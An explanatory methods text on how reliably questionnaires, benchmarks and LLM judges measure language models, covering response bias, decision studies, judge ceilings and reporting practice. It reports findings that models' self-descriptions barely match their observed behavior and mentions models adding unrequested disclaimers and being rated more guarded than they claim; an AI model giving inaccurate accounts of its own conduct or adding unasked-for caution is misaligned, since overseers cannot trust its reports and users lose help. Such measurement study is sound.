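In questionnaires about personality, values or behavior, a person or model rates statements such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Averaging the ratings for a group of statements gives a score for a trait such as neuroticism, and the trait scores together form a profile. Language models' trait scores are often similar when the test is repeated, but a model can repeat its answers for reasons unrelated to the trait.

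### Early retests

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the same questionnaires twice in December 2022, five days apart. They retested six more models in June 2024. For each of 21 scales, they calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) across the items, which shows whether a model kept its pattern of high and low answers. Llama 3 showed at least fair agreement on 17 scales and GPT-4o on 16, compared with only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini.

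Some of the low values may be misleading. Several models had a kappa of exactly zero on the four-item altruism scale, but a model that answers 5, 5, 5 and 5 in one session and 5, 5, 5 and 4 in the next would also get zero, even though three of its four answers match. High values on short scales are also uncertain. GPT-4's ICC for political orientation was 0.75, but with only three items its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.70 to 0.99.

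Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, varied the prompt instead. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 8B a 44-item personality test in 2,500 settings each, combining five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders. GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points across settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 between people. When they retested it every two weeks for about four months, its average scores changed by at most 0.28 points.

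Huang and colleagues called this reliability satisfactory, but if models' true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability coefficient would be only 0.5. About 3% of GPT-3.5's results were outliers, nearly all from Arabic or Chinese prompts that numbered the answer options and used 1 for the strongest agreement.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, studied internal consistency in 18 models, from Google's PaLM to GPT-4o, using measures including Cronbach's alpha, which applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the average correlation between items. They varied the prompts in 1,250 ways, including 50 short biographies for the model to adopt. Alpha was in the mid to high 0.90s for a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model trained to follow instructions, and between −0.55 and 0.67 for the version without that training. Among instruction-trained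 models, larger ones were more consistent. Because the variation in scores comes from the prompts, these coefficients show how coherently a model plays a role, not how stable its default answers are.

### Single answers and averages

Newer studies again found that averages over items are more consistent than answers to single items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale, and the models' averages over those items correlated at 0.915 across the two questionnaires.

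People's answers to single items are not very repeatable either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a correlation of 0.61 between 2,058 people's answers to the same items about four weeks apart. The similar figure for models is less impressive, because models did not go through a month of events and changing moods between tests.

Averaging repeated administrations also raises reliability. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), the ICC for a single administration of a personality test ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o mini to 0.96 for Gemini, but it was above 0.91 for every system after averaging. Describing a particular situation in the prompt lowered the single-administration ICC for every system.

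### A questionnaire about chatbot behavior

Human personality tests include questions about parties and moods, which may mean little for a chatbot. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time.

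Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to build five scales from 100 of the statements. The scales are responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha across models was at least 0.930 for each scale.

The correlations of at least 0.965 between runs are between averages. Contreras averaged runs 1 to 15 for each model and correlated the results with the averages of runs 16 to 30. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of one run:

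ρ_1 = ρ_15 / (15 − 14ρ_15)

If the runs are independent, the estimated reliability of a single run is 0.65 for deference and 0.92 for verbosity. The deference figure is low partly because the models barely differed on that scale, with every score between 1.01 and 1.98. Any drift between the first and second halves would also lower the correlation, so a single run may be more reliable than these estimates suggest.

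An appendix gives alpha for each model separately, treating its 30 runs as 30 test-takers. Of the 125 values, three are 1.00 and the rest range from −0.86 to 0.49. We would expect low values even from a perfectly stable model, because alpha depends on real differences between test-takers, and 30 runs of one model all have the same true score. Each item also had its own conversation, so two answers from run 7 share only the run number. The three values of 1.00 are harder to explain, because independent answers shouldn't vary together. The appendix's split-half figures, which pair a model's odd-numbered runs with its even-numbered ones, have the same problem as alpha. The standard deviation of each model's score between runs would be more informative.

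### Comparing self-descriptions with behavior

To test whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras sent every model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 answers on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings of their answers was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

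Noisy ratings limit how high this correlation can be. A typical model's rating score came from 37 ratings, and these scores had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62. The ceiling in the table is the square root of the product of the questionnaire's and the rating scores' reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects for noise, as disattenuation did for the subscales.

| Scale | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
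|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The evidence of a mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above. Even after correction, the upper confidence limit for guardedness is only about 0.21.

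Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is high, but the correction also widens the interval, from an observed (−0.18, 0.70) to roughly (−0.3, 1.3), so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a perfect one. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Counting features of the text gave similar results without any raters. Self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, though it correlated at 0.35 with how often the model offered further help. People's verbosity ratings correlated at 0.44 with word count, so they picked up real differences in length.

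Self-descriptions of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so relying on LLM judges would have made this scale look much better. The difference was significant when tested alone (p = 0.04), but not after correcting for the five scales. One possible reason for the difference is that training shapes both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings around the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds.

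The results also depended on the type of item. Contreras wrote both statements and scenarios for 12 kinds of behavior and compared how the two ranked the models. The average correlation was −0.067, so a model's rank could be very stable on the statements and completely different on the scenarios.

### How a response bias produces a stable score

A response bias is a tendency to favor one end of the scale, or one labeled option, whatever the question asks. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured it in 56 models, using a 300-item personality test and data from 20,993 people. About half of the items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them indicates a low level of the trait. Their model of an answer is:

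x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here x_ij is model i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the model's trait level, b_i is its bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

Two items from neuroticism scales show how bias affects a score. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Suppose three models answer as follows, with no noise:

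| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait level | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bias | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Answer to "I worry about things" | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer to "I keep my cool" | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuroticism score from the first item | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuroticism score from the second item | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuroticism score from both | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Every score in the table would be the same on every rerun. Even so, P looks 2 points more neurotic than Q on the first item and 2 points less neurotic on the second, though the two models have the same trait level. Averaging the two items cancels the bias.

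The same logic gives a test for a whole group. A model's average answer is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of these averages across models is σ_b² − σ_θ², and each average has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ² if we ignore noise. Their correlation, ρ, therefore gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

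For people, the correlation was between −0.82 and −0.69 on the five traits, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people. For language models, the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.81, so bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models. The share was still 78% to 87% after excluding five models that gave the same answer to every item.

Language models can misread statements containing "not", but this is not a good explanation here, because leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negations hardly changed the correlations. Huang and colleagues criticized an earlier study of this kind, arguing that its opposing items were not strict opposites. This objection largely does not apply to Meyer and colleagues' test, because the human respondents treated its two sets of items as opposites.

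Response bias can also produce a high alpha. After reverse-keyed answers are flipped, the covariance between two items is σ_θ² + σ_b² if they are keyed in the same direction and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they are keyed in opposite directions, where σ_θ² is the trait variance and σ_b² is the bias variance. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about risk-taking. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for language models and −0.41 for people. The models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but around zero or negative on balanced scales.

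This is a problem for Contreras's scales. In the published scoring key, agreement counts in the same direction for every statement within a scale. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements lowers the responsiveness score. One of them describes treating instructions as a starting point and another describes following them exactly, yet disagreeing with either raises the score. A model that disagreed with every statement would get the highest possible score.

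Contreras had written about half of the original statements as reverse-keyed, but factor analysis grouped them by how the models answered. We would expect this if response bias shaped many of the answers. A single tendency to agree can't explain all five scales, though, because it would make them all strongly correlated, and seven of the ten correlations between scales were at most 0.28 in absolute value.

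Contreras also gave the models a standard personality test. Alpha for extraversion was 0.167 with all the items and 0.932 with only the forward-keyed items, which the later analyses used. If Meyer and colleagues are right, dropping the reverse-keyed items may have raised alpha by keeping the bias in the score.

### What the questionnaires do measure

Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of a model's response bias were stable, especially across similar questionnaires. This bias could matter in practice, for example if someone uses a model to fill in rating scales.

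Models can also respond to the content of a questionnaire when given a role. Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item test as Meyer and colleagues. About half of its items are reverse-keyed, so response bias alone could not have produced alphas above 0.90. Asking for a particular level of a trait changed the scores as intended in most of the models tested and affected the social media posts that models wrote. These results are evidence that models can express a requested personality, though they could still have no distinctive personality by default.

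Newer and larger models often repeat their answers more consistently. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models played the same 30 survey respondents 20 times. The median single-run ICC was 0.87, and 23 of 31 models reached the human benchmark of 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93, but the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano only 0.56. A model can repeat its answers for a simulated person even if that person would answer differently.

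Response bias was also weaker in Meyer and colleagues' ten proprietary models, which included Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. It matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and all date from before the summer of 2026. Among the open models, size made little difference to response bias.

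The weak link between self-description and behavior may also partly reflect how Contreras measured behavior. Twenty requests cover only some of the situations in which a model could be bold or guarded, and the reliability of the human ratings was often low. Dividing the overall correlation by the average ceiling of 0.65 raises its upper confidence limit from 0.18 to about 0.28. This limit still rules out a strong relationship on average, but it doesn't rule one out for every individual scale.

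### Checks before calling a score a disposition

An evaluator who wants to claim that a stable score reflects how a model tends to behave can make these checks:

1. Ask each item in a new conversation over several runs, and report the reliability of one run as well as of the average.
2. Score the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. Half the gap between the two trait scores estimates the model's bias. If all the items point the same way, write opposing ones. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items, but they have not tested this.
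3. Measure the same trait with different wordings, answer orders and item formats, and see whether the models keep their order.
4. Compare the scores with behavior in realistic tasks, after estimating how reliable the behavioral measure is. Raising its reliability from 0.31 to 0.70 would take about five times as many ratings, spread over new answers.
5. Include human ratings or countable features of the text, because LLM judges may share the tested models' idea of good behavior.

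## Deciding how many items, runs and judges to use, and what to report

An evaluator who can collect 500 answers per model could ask 500 questions once or 50 questions ten times. A decision study compares such designs before the evaluator runs them. The evaluator estimates the variance components in a pilot, then uses them to calculate the generalizability coefficient, G, for each design's number of items and runs.

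### Projecting from a pilot

Suppose a pilot gives the variances used in earlier sections: 0.0025 for models' overall ability, 0.05 for stable differences on particular items and 0.10 for run noise. With n_i items and n_r runs, the reliability of a ranking that should hold on new items is:

G = 0.0025 / [0.0025 + 0.05/n_i + 0.10/(n_i × n_r)]

If the claim covers only the same items, 0.05/n_i counts as signal and goes into the numerator too. The table compares four ways to allocate 500 answers per model.

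| Items | Runs | Reliability on new items | Reliability on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

All four designs have the same run noise, because each averages 500 answers. They differ in how much a model's strengths on particular items affect its score.

Few claims concern only the items in the test. Wang gives two exceptions, a driving test whose questions are public and a specific unsolved problem that people want a model to solve.

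The same formula gives the number of items needed for a target reliability. To reach 0.90 on new items, this evaluator needs 540 items with one run, 360 with two or 216 with ten. Even with unlimited runs, the test would need 180 items. Reruns reduce the number of items needed but raise the number of answers per model from 540 to 720 with two runs and 2,160 with ten.

That trade is worthwhile only if items are expensive. Let c_i be the cost of preparing one item and c_r the cost of running it once on all the models. The best number of runs is then:

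n_r = √[ (c_i / c_r) × (σ_e² / σ_mi²) ]

With these variances, ten runs per item are best if an item costs 50 times as much as a run. If good items are available for free, it is better to run each one once and repeat items only after using them all.

The pilot needs at least two runs, to separate run noise from stable differences on items, and as many models as possible. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between models runs from about 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimate, so the projected reliability of 0.89 for 500 items could be from 0.80 to 0.97. The pilot's models should also be about as capable as those the evaluator wants to compare, because reliability depends on which models are compared.

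A rough pilot can show which design change would help most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that decision studies picked the most useful change in all 1,000 simulations under the default settings. In a test on real data, a small pilot led to the same broad advice as a study eight times as large.

### The minimum detectable difference

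The minimum detectable difference (MDD) is the smallest gap between two models that a design can tell from noise. Unlike G, it does not use the variance between models, which is hard to estimate. With σ_δ² as the sum of all the error terms in the denominator of G:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²)

The 2 is there because both models' scores contain error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. In the worked example, the MDD for claims about new items is 4.8 points with 500 items run once and 9.6 points with 50 items run ten times. For claims about the same items, it is 3.9 points in both designs.

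If the true difference equals the MDD, the result will be significant only about half the time. Researchers can use a power analysis to choose a design with a better chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, 2.8 replaces 1.96 in the formula, which raises the detectable difference from 4.8 points to 6.9. Detecting a 3-point difference with an 80% chance would take about 2,600 items run once each or 1,050 items run ten times each.

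These figures use average variances across all the models. Comparisons between closely related models usually need fewer items.

### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

When LLM judges do the scoring, G has more error terms. For n_j judges:

σ_δ² = σ_mi²/n_i + σ_mj²/n_j + σ_mij²/(n_i × n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

The second term, σ_mj²/n_j, comes from judges favoring particular models. It doesn't contain n_i, so adding items doesn't reduce it, and it sets the ceiling on reliability mentioned earlier.

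To estimate the ceiling, Anand used a crossed design, in which every judge scores every system's answer to every item. This separates a judge's general strictness from its bias toward a particular system. On each of three public benchmarks, the systems were 14 models, each with three prompt settings. Anand chose the items in a fourth set because systems' scores on them differed widely.

Three of the panel's nine judges were included only to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one judge reached through another provider. The table shows the ceiling on reliability with a single judge, and the number of judges needed for 30 items to reach a reliability of 0.80.

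| Items from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

Both halves of the table use the same answers and differ only in the range of judges to which the ranking should generalize. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies that range. If the claim is only that one particular judge prefers model A, that judge's preferences are part of the signal and the ceiling does not apply.

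The instructions given to judges matter as much as the number of judges. Anand also scored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and supply reference answers for some questions. Replacing a generic 0–5 scale with these instructions on the same material raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

The number of items needed rises steeply as the target reliability approaches the ceiling. With MT-Bench's own instructions, a reliability of 0.75 requires 77 items with one judge or 30 with two, and 0.78 requires 209 items with one judge or 30 with three. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

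Extra judges help only if they differ. When Anand accessed the same model through two providers, the variance between providers was at most 5% of the variance between different current models. Among five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Five judges from different developers are therefore better evidence of whether other judges would agree than five from one developer.

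The reliability of human ratings is also limited because raters favor particular systems. On one older dataset of article summaries, the variance from this favoritism, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Using 50 items and nine LLM judges instead of ten items and one judge raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but accuracy, measured by correlation with the experts' ranking, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

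Anand also calculated how best to divide a fixed number of judgments. With 120 judgments per MT-Bench system, the best split was 30 items and four judges, and with 1,080 it was 108 items and ten judges. Asking the same judge to score the same answer twice was never worthwhile. This finding doesn't extend to generating new answers, because the judges rescored stored ones.

### Scores or preferences

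A judge can pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Judges may agree on which answer is better even when they disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 items, showing each pair in both orders. This test gave the ceiling of 0.986 mentioned earlier, which was still between 0.95 and 0.97 without the models from 2023.

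The advantage of coming first averaged 8.6 points in the same test, but it varied between systems and reached 25 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

Pairwise tests can miss small improvements despite the high ceiling. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and differences that large are easy to rank. With one judge, the MDD was 19.1 points for 30 items and 9.8 points for 805 items, the full length of AlpacaEval 2. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. Their median was 7.0 points, and 70% were smaller than the MDD at the benchmarks' full lengths.

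The published variances suggest that the judge ceiling causes this, although Anand attributes it to small effects measured on a few hundred items. The variance from judges favoring particular systems was 0.0011, which alone gives an MDD of 9.2 points with unlimited items. At 805 items, it makes up about 90% of the error variance, so adding a second judge would help much more than adding items. The estimate is uncertain, and other analyses of the same experiment imply an MDD of 5 to 13 points with unlimited items.

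All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were below the benchmark's MDD of 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale, but this comparison is weaker evidence against individual papers. The MDD comes from the generic instructions, the nine-judge panel and a varied group of systems. Many papers instead compare a model with a modified version of itself, and judges may treat such similar models more alike. The 17 improvements could be real, but a single judge's scores are not enough to establish them.

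### Ranking models or complete agents

Each of Anand's systems was a model with a particular prompt setting. MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404 when the aim was to rank models rather than these systems. Whether to rank models or systems also matters for agents, which combine a model with a scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The reliability of rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A company choosing a complete agent can use the first range, because it will get any advantage specific to that combination. Someone who wants to know which model is better in general has to count that advantage as error, and so should use the second range.

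Scaffolds limit reliability the same way judges do. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of model rankings would rise by at most 0.097 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests agents on reproducing published research. The intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web, because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The data also contained too few repeated runs to estimate how many runs an agent test needs.

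For a claim about agent tasks in general, spreading the tasks over several benchmarks is better than taking them all from one. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running everything cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71.

The pooled estimates also predicted model rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.789 compared with 0.463. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models. Pooling also depends on the benchmarks measuring something in common, which was much less true of the four safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

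### How prompts and judges change the level of a score

A strict judge lowers every model's score, which matters little for a ranking but a lot for a claim such as "94% of answers are safe". Messing measured this kind of error on 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and five wordings of the prompt. These are the main sources of variance in the average safety rating:

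| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording overall | under 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% |

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and running each one eight times with each of the three judges would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges differ, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Messing's analysis also doesn't estimate whether judges favor particular models, so it can't replace Anand's for ranking models.

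On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, items accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for 2.7%. The best plan was to use every available question once before adding wordings. A design that asked each question three times in the same words had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same budget.

The prompt-related share depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, because many of the answers were cut off. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Evaluators should decide which wordings are acceptable before seeing the scores.

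If an evaluator uses only one judge and one wording, collecting more data can make the reported margin of error less trustworthy, because the confidence interval narrows around the result for that setup rather than the average across judges and wordings. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time.

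### Deciding when to stop

Some evaluators keep adding runs until the average seems to settle. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found a fault in such a rule while checking his own study, which had asked language models to identify the parts of a prompt, two to five times each. The rule was to find the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed close to the average of all the runs. Every case passes by the end, however noisy the results, because the last running average is the average of all the runs.

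Of 98 combinations of model and prompt, 48 passed only at that last step. The documentation also described the tolerance as relative to the average, but the code used a fixed amount of 0.05 parts. With a 5% relative tolerance, only 18 would have passed at the last step. The SimpleAudit stability test had a similar problem.

A safer method is to choose a target standard error and calculate the number of runs from the pilot. If s is the standard deviation between single runs, the number of runs needed for a claim about the same items is:

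k = (s / target standard error)²

If s is 1.4 points and the target is 0.5, this gives eight runs. The item-level method can estimate s well from two or three pilot runs if the test has a few hundred items and the item scores within a run do not shift up or down together.

Fixing the number of runs in advance also matters when comparing models. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. Statistical methods designed for repeated testing also avoid this problem.

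### What published evaluations leave out

Anand assembled 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 of them and found 227 that used an LLM judge to compare systems. A language model then recorded what each paper disclosed:

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
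| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

Fewer than one paper in four stated whether its authors had repeated the evaluation. A person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers and disagreed with the model about repetition in only one. The two disagreed more often about judge versions, so the 38.8% is less certain. Some authors may have repeated their evaluations without mentioning it.

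Papers and leaderboards that give a margin of error often include only run noise. According to Messing, OpenAI based the intervals in its GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report for that model, on repeated attempts at the same problems, and acknowledged that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Wang criticized Terminal-Bench 2.0's published intervals for the same reason. Those intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, but none remained separate once Messing allowed for different tasks and scaffolds.

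The margin of error should depend on whether the claim is about performance on a fixed benchmark or on similar new questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST explains that this formula is valid for similar new questions but gives too wide a margin for a fixed benchmark. Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can give narrower margins for new questions, but they require more assumptions.

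Official guidance now covers part of this. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide with a section on analyzing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends running several trials per item, using power analysis to choose the number of items, checking LLM judges against human ratings, reporting standard errors or intervals, and keeping full logs from both the tested model and the judge.

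The network's guide does not set a minimum number of runs or cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes agent tests, refusal tests and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it leaves out many of the measures whose stability is least certain. It does note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

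The guide suggests setting aside 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts, so that prompts aren't tuned on the questions used for the final score. On a small benchmark, this can make the score much less reliable. With 500 items, only 100 to 150 would be left for the final score, and reliability on new items in the worked example would fall from 0.89 to between 0.63 and 0.71. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more, so an evaluator could tune on 50 items and keep 450, for a reliability of 0.88.

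Sarkar's audit shows why the raw results and analysis rules belong in the report too. Some models had answered the same prompt in more than one round of testing, and two reasonable rules for combining the rounds gave different scores for four of the eight models. When he resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. The provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks, but he could still check the conclusions because he had saved the outputs of most runs.

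### An example report

The following invented report compares how two chatbots respond to harmful requests. It states how stable the result is separately for the whole test, one category and single requests.

| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often Model A responds safely to requests like these, and whether it does so more often than Model B |
| Design | 500 requests in ten categories of 50. Five runs per model over two days, alternating between dated versions of the models. Temperature 1, with a new conversation for each request |
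| Judges | Three models from different developers, with the majority label deciding. The majority matched human labels on 94% of 300 answers |
| Missing answers | 11 of 5,000 requests failed at first and succeeded when repeated |
| Aggregate | Model A responded safely 92.0% of the time. The standard error is 0.3 points for these requests and 1.0 for new ones. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The three judges' separate results were 90.9%, 91.8% and 93.4% |
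| Comparison | Model A led by 2.5 points, with an MDD of 1.9 for new requests. Its lead was 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 points with the three separate judges |
| Subscale | The lowest category was self-harm, at 84.0%, with a standard error of 4.3 points for new requests. It was 8.9 points below the rest, which is not significant after correcting for ten categories |
| Items | Two runs disagreed on 6.0% of requests on average. Model A was safe in all five runs on 419 requests, unsafe in all five on 16, and mixed on 65 |
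| One request | Request 212 got an unsafe answer in 7 of 100 additional runs, a rate of 7% with a 95% interval from 3% to 14% |
| Not covered | Other judges, other wordings of the requests, and later versions of the models |
| Files | Every answer, judge label, date and setting, with the analysis code |

The report gives no reliability coefficient because two models are too few to estimate the variance between models. Its standard errors and minimum detectable difference (MDD) don't depend on that variance.

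Readers can check the run noise from the item results. Of the 65 mixed requests, 45 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The item-level method gives a variance of 0.20 for each four-to-one split and 0.30 for each three-to-two split, so σ_run² is (45 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.30) / 500, or 0.030. Doubling this gives the 6.0% flip rate, and √(0.030/500) gives the standard deviation of 0.8 points for a single run.

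The self-harm result needs a follow-up even though it isn't significant. Testing another 150 requests in that category, and analyzing them separately from the first 50, would give an estimate of the safe-response rate with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 419 requests that got safe answers all five times also need care, because any one of them could still have a failure rate as high as 45%.
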